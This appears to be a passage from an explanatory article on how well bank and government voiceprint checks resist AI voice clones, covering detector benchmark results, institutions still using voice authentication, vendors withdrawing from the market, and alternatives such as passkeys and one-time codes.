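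By late 2026 the best published results on compressed speech were far better. Neural Defend, which sells detection software, tested its ARCAS 290M model on all 680,774 recordings in the main ASVspoof 5 test. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported an equal error rate of 0.14% overall and between 0.10% and 0.29% in the telephone-quality conditions. The model missed 302 fakes and raised 219 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 0.16%. At that rate, about 1,600 customers would still be wrongly flagged in the million-call example, which has at most 100 clones.

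### Unfamiliar clones

Detectors have more trouble with speech from generators that were not in their training data. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on new speakers whose voices were cloned by the same three systems that had supplied its training data. On speech from eight other synthesizers, the rate rose to 24.84%.

That second test was small, with 157 genuine clips and 169 synthetic ones. Treating the error rate as the share of synthetic clips that the detector missed gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32%, and even 19% is a poor result. Many of the clips came from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose makers may have picked flattering examples. The detector trained on Mandarin lost much less accuracy when the language changed, with error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets.

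The ASVspoof organisers found the same weakness. They invited the five leading teams to run their systems on samples from older contests and on clips of celebrities and politicians collected online, and four accepted. Error rates of 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 rose above 10% in all but one case and reached 26.63% in the worst. Newer detectors therefore don't automatically handle older fakes.

Dowerah and colleagues made a broader comparison in September 2025, with 12 open detectors and three commercial ones on 14 collections of speech. These are the equal error rates of the commercial systems, the open detector with the lowest average, and AASIST, a widely used older design:

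| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | Public figures, online clips | Average of 14 collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39% | 9.92% | 1.26% | 3.05% |
| Syntra (commercial) | 1.48% | 15.96% | 3.97% | 5.76% |
| Resemble (commercial) | 1.32% | 16.29% | 3.94% | 10.69% |
| XLSR+SLS (open) | 0.23% | 18.76% | 7.45% | 13.84% |
| AASIST (open) | 0.82% | 35.53% | 43.00% | 34.49% |

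Results in the first column are a poor predictor of results in the others. AASIST beats two of the commercial systems in that column but does little better than chance on the online clips. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open detectors, since nearly all of them were trained only on the 2019 data, but a bank's detector will also have to handle audio from generators built after it was trained.

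Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. By November 2026, newer models from Resemble and Whispeak had ASVspoof 5 error rates of 0.45% and 0.71% on the same leaderboard, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. Some caution is sensible because the contest's recordings and answers are now public and developers have had time to learn them. Neural Defend said it had not tuned its model to any of the tests.

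Neural Defend reported weaker results for ARCAS 290M on social media clips in 14 languages, mostly from unknown generators, where its equal error rate was 11.05%. At its normal setting, it missed 21% of the fakes and flagged 4% of the genuine clips. These error rates may overstate the difficulty for banks, because social media clips often contain music and editing that a bank would not hear on a call. ARCAS 290M was also weaker on speech replayed through a loudspeaker, which Gatekeeper checks for separately. Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledged that tests like theirs don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector, as a criminal trying to get into an account has good reason to do.

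None of these public results names a Nuance product. Héctor Delgado, one of the ASVspoof 5 organisers, works at Microsoft, so the company has had in-house expertise in this kind of testing. Neither of Nuance's posts gives a Gatekeeper score on a public test set, so a bank choosing a supplier could not have compared Gatekeeper's 86% with any of the figures above.

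## Who still relies on voiceprints, and is that reasonable?

Most of Nuance's best-known clients still offered voiceprints in late 2026. Barclays, once its showcase customer, is probably the exception.

Under Services Australia's instructions, last updated on 9 November 2026, people who phone Centrelink or Child Support can still enter a customer number, repeat the passphrase and skip the PIN and security questions. The department still promises that its system can detect impersonators and recordings, more than three years after the system accepted Evershed's cloned voice. The department may have installed better detection since then, but it gives customers no test results.

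The line now asks for a Customer Access Number and accepts the customer reference number only from people who don't have an access number. This could help if the department keeps the access number off its letters, but it doesn't help customers who have only a reference number.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) still uses voiceprints too. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), published on 23 January, says callers who don't enrol must answer a series of questions on every call. The office normally asks for consent, but it also creates some voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records, presumably so it can recognise the same intruder later.

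When Barclays extended voice checks to all its customers in 2016, Finextra reported that the bank was dropping passwords. Barclays' undated web pages on telephone banking describe passcodes again. *How do I register for Telephone Banking?* tells customers to expect a membership number and a five-digit passcode in separate letters. Customers who call from the bank's app, where they have already logged in, skip the security questions, according to Barclays.

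A complaint from early 2026 also suggests that Barclays no longer relies on voice to approve large phone payments. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5985094*, a customer called Mr H wanted to send £3,500 by phone but had no passcode, so Barclays limited him to £500 a day, payable only to someone he had paid before. The bank said its limits depend on how thoroughly a caller has proved their identity. It gave one-time codes, online banking logins and telephone passcodes as examples, but didn't mention voice. This doesn't prove that Barclays has switched off its voice check.

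Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still uses "My voice is my password", the phrase Cox's voice clone spoke in 2023, and tells customers that "only you" can get into the account by voice. Lloyds advises people who use a speech synthesiser to talk not to enrol, because some synthesisers share the same voice. The bank therefore accepts that a machine can produce a matching voice, but it warns only customers who rely on a synthesiser. Its sister bank Halifax uses voice recognition as one of several checks, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*.

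Vanguard lists voice verification alongside passkeys and the temporary security codes it requires as a second proof of identity. It promises to reimburse unauthorised withdrawals if customers have guarded their passwords and codes, secured their devices and watched their accounts. The conditions do not require customers to keep their voices private, so a customer whose voice a thief had cloned should still qualify.

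### Promises about copying

Other institutions make promises that are hard to defend. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* tells business customers that "nobody can copy your voiceprint", and the American investment company Fidelity makes the same claim about its conversational check. In 2025 the British tax authority HMRC went further, promising in its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* that its security measures will stop anyone else from using or copying a customer's voice.

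The claim about voiceprints may be true in the narrow sense that a thief who stole the stored file might not be able to turn it back into speech or use it elsewhere. But none of the journalists needed the file, because they copied the voice itself, and HMRC can't stop someone from recording a voice from a podcast.

HMRC also stores the recordings it makes voiceprints from, and Services Australia keeps a customer's enrolment recording even after deleting the voiceprint. A thief would find such a recording very useful because it contains the passphrase in the customer's own voice. There is no sign that anyone has stolen one.

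Some institutions are expanding their use of voice. HMRC was testing a new way to enrol callers in February 2025. NatWest, a British bank, planned to change its legal basis for processing biometric data, including voices, from customers' consent to its "legitimate interests" on 20 May 2026, according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*.

### The suppliers pull back

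Nuance had 80% to 90% of the voice biometrics market when Microsoft bought it, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025). Amazon announced in May 2025 that it would end support for its voice check, and Google removed its version from its website two months later. Matt Smallman, founder of SymNex Consulting, told Mitchell that Nuance's Gatekeeper had not "officially" been on sale since July 2024, though organisations were still buying and using it and Microsoft had set no end date. Smallman was 95% sure that it would be gone or look very different within five years.

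Cloned voices were only part of the reason. Voice checks are a niche product that needs a lot of hands-on work with each client, which doesn't suit how Microsoft sells software. Smallman said that Amazon and Google had offered cheap products without the synthetic speech detection that top banks needed. As clones became harder to detect, the risk of an embarrassing failure made it easier for both companies to leave.

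Competitors give Gatekeeper's users much firmer deadlines. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a sales page, puts the end of support at December 2025 for the cloud version and June 2026 for software on a client's own machines. *Nuance to Stop Supporting On-Premise Contact Centers* (Mitchell, 2024), an article mainly about Nuance's speech recognition and text-to-speech products, gives the same dates.

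Genesys, which resold Nuance's software to call centres, originally expected support for SecuritySuite, Nuance's biometrics package, to end on 30 June 2026 (Genesys' *End of Life Announcement* (2024)). It moved the date to 30 June 2028 after Microsoft revised its schedule in October 2024. New customers can't buy the package, and existing ones can't add licences after June 2027. These dates don't apply to the cloud version of Gatekeeper.

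Clients with permanent licences may keep running SecuritySuite after 2028 without support. That would be a bad idea for any client that relies on it to catch cloned voices. Detectors struggle with speech generators missing from their training data, and an unsupported detector would fall further behind every year.

Microsoft is still developing voice checks, however. In August 2026 it announced voice biometrics for Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its cloud software for call centres. It scheduled a public preview for 31 August (*MC1454344*, 2026) and the full release for 15 September (*MC1453623*, 2026). Callers can enrol and prove their identity by voice while talking to either a person or an AI agent. Organisations can add one-time codes sent by text, but don't have to.

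It isn't clear whether the feature uses Nuance's technology. *Introduction to Nuance Gatekeeper integration (preview)* describes an earlier version, for a related product, to which Microsoft gave Nuance's name, but Microsoft doesn't mention Nuance in either 2026 notice. It also doesn't mention synthetic speech detection, and in 2024 Nuance told organisations to avoid any voice check without it. The notices are short, so that omission may mean little, but a buyer should ask about synthetic speech detection first.

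### Has anyone stolen money this way?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using a cloned voice to pass a voiceprint check and take money. ABA Banking Journal (2024), an American trade magazine, wrote that criminals had used AI voice clips to get into financial accounts, but this general statement is much weaker evidence than a case with a named bank and a known loss.

The lack of known cases counts somewhat in the banks' favour. Voice cloning has been cheap since at least early 2023, and a wave of thefts through voice checks would probably have produced lawsuits or complaints to ombudsmen by now. But a successful call with a cloned voice looks normal in the bank's records, so a few thefts could easily have gone unnoticed.

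The known losses come from frauds that deceived people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, October 2026) reported that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from Fideuram. *Deepfake Attack* (2026), a blog post from CaraComp, which sells face recognition, describes a cloned-voice call followed by a bank transfer. In another case, a finance worker at a multinational company sent $25 million after a call from an AI copy of the chief financial officer's voice, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). These cases show that criminals can make a lot of money with cloned voices, but not that a clone fooled a voiceprint check.

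Industry statistics don't separate the two kinds of fraud either. The same magazine reported that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. But flagged calls can be genuine. ARCAS 290M, the detector that did so well on ASVspoof 5, had a false alarm rate of 0.16% there, which would flag one genuine call in 625 even if nobody were attacking the bank. The magazine's figure may come from different checks, but it can't be treated as a count of cloned callers.

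### Would the alternatives be any better?

OpenAI advises phasing out voice authentication, and Tobac calls for multi-factor authentication. Both assume that organisations have something better to use. Nuance disputed this in 2024, arguing that the alternative was a return to security questions and PINs, which it called "a favorite playground of professional fraudsters".

Nuance had a product to sell, but two Financial Ombudsman Service cases support part of its argument. In *DRN-3753747*, a Barclays customer complained that a fraudster had phoned the bank and set up online access to his account. In *DRN-4896113*, a fraudster changed the phone number on a Halifax customer's account, and the customer argued that voice recognition would probably have prevented it. He may have been right if the fraudster made the change by phone and had no clone of the customer's voice.

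One-time codes have a different weakness, because customers can be talked into giving them away. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Unauthorised payments following OTP scam* (2025) describes a couple who shared a code with someone they believed was from their bank. In the ombudsman's *Multiple unauthorised payments following an impersonation scam* (2025), a woman lost £24,000 after a caller persuaded her to share several codes and install software that gave the thief control of her devices.

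Mitchell's 2025 article, which draws on the interview with Smallman, calls scams like these the biggest threat that cloned voices pose to customers. An attacker can pretend to be a bank employee and ask for a password, which threatens passwords far more than voiceprints. That is a good reason not to replace voice checks with more secrets that customers could be tricked into revealing. But the attacker could also use the customer's speech from the same call to clone their voice, so these scams put voiceprints at some risk too.

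Nuance's comparison also relies on voice checks replacing the weak security questions, which they usually don't. Lloyds falls back on security questions when Voice ID fails, so a thief who knows the answers doesn't need a voice clone.

Suppose a thief has a 40% chance of passing the voice check with a cloned voice and, independently, a 30% chance of answering the security questions. If the bank accepts either, the thief's chance of getting in is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%. If the bank requires both, the chance is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. These percentages are invented, but passing either check is generally easier than passing both. A voice check that customers can use instead of questions gives thieves a second way in, unless a failed match makes the bank more suspicious of the caller.

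With HSBC's *Voice ID*, customers say a short phrase instead of entering two random digits from their security number. A thief who knows nothing about the number has a 1% chance of guessing both digits, or about 3% over three separate tries. A good voice clone could succeed much more often. But the digits give no protection against a thief who has tricked the customer into revealing the whole number, so the voice check is better in that case.

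Another disadvantage of voices is that people can't replace them the way they can replace passwords or devices. The tax office lets customers delete a voiceprint and enrol again, but the new one would describe the same voice, so a clone that matched the old one would probably match it too. The only real remedy is to stop using the voice check.

The strongest alternative uses something the customer has, such as a passkey. This secret digital key stays on a phone or computer and answers a new challenge at each login, so the customer has nothing to read out to a scammer. An ordinary phone call can't carry that exchange, but a banking app can confirm the customer's identity before connecting a call. Barclays does this for calls from its app. In Ulster Bank's *In-app secure call*, the bank sends a notification, and the customer logs in and confirms their identity before talking to anyone. This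 also helps the customer know they are really talking to the bank.

Security tied to a device can fail too. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Inadequate security left bank liable for customer's $56,000 loss* (2024) describes a son who knew his father's phone passcode, added his own face to the phone's face recognition, and made 26 transactions through the banking app. The ombudsman held the bank responsible. But the son needed the phone, whereas someone with a cloned voice and a Centrelink number can call from anywhere.

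| Method | What a thief needs | What the customer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint plus a customer number | A good clone and a letter showing the number | Delete the voiceprint, but not change the voice |
| Security questions | Answers from a data breach or a scam call | Change a password, but not a date of birth |
| One-time code by text | The customer's phone, or a customer who gives away the code | Stop sharing codes, since each one soon expires |
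| Voiceprint plus a registered phone | A good clone and the phone, or a way to change the registered number | Have the bank block the phone |
| Call from a logged-in app | The unlocked phone, or remote control of it | Remove the phone and register another |

Santander's combination of a voiceprint and a registered phone is much easier to justify than a voiceprint with a semi-public number. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* presents it mainly as a way to spare customers from keying in numbers, but it also means that a cloned voice alone isn't enough to get in. Vahl's clone got through, but she was calling from her registered phone. Smallman thought phone companies could greatly improve call security by giving businesses data that confirms which device is calling.

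What a successful voice check unlocks also matters. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* says that the American broker may still ask for a PIN before higher-risk transactions. It is reasonable to require only a voice check to hear a balance and a PIN to move money, though balances and transaction lists can still help a scammer sound convincing.

Centrelink's use of voiceprints on its self-service line, which Evershed's voice clone got past, is the hardest to justify. Voiceprints are convenient for people who call often and struggle with PINs, but Centrelink could keep them for simple enquiries and ask for a second proof of identity before anyone changes bank details or orders a replacement card.

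That second proof can't always be an app. Mr H, the Barclays customer, had no mobile number registered with the bank and couldn't use online banking, so he had to visit a branch to make his payment. For people like him, a passcode sent by post and a call back to a known landline would be slower than a voiceprint, but a thief with only a cloned voice couldn't get past either.
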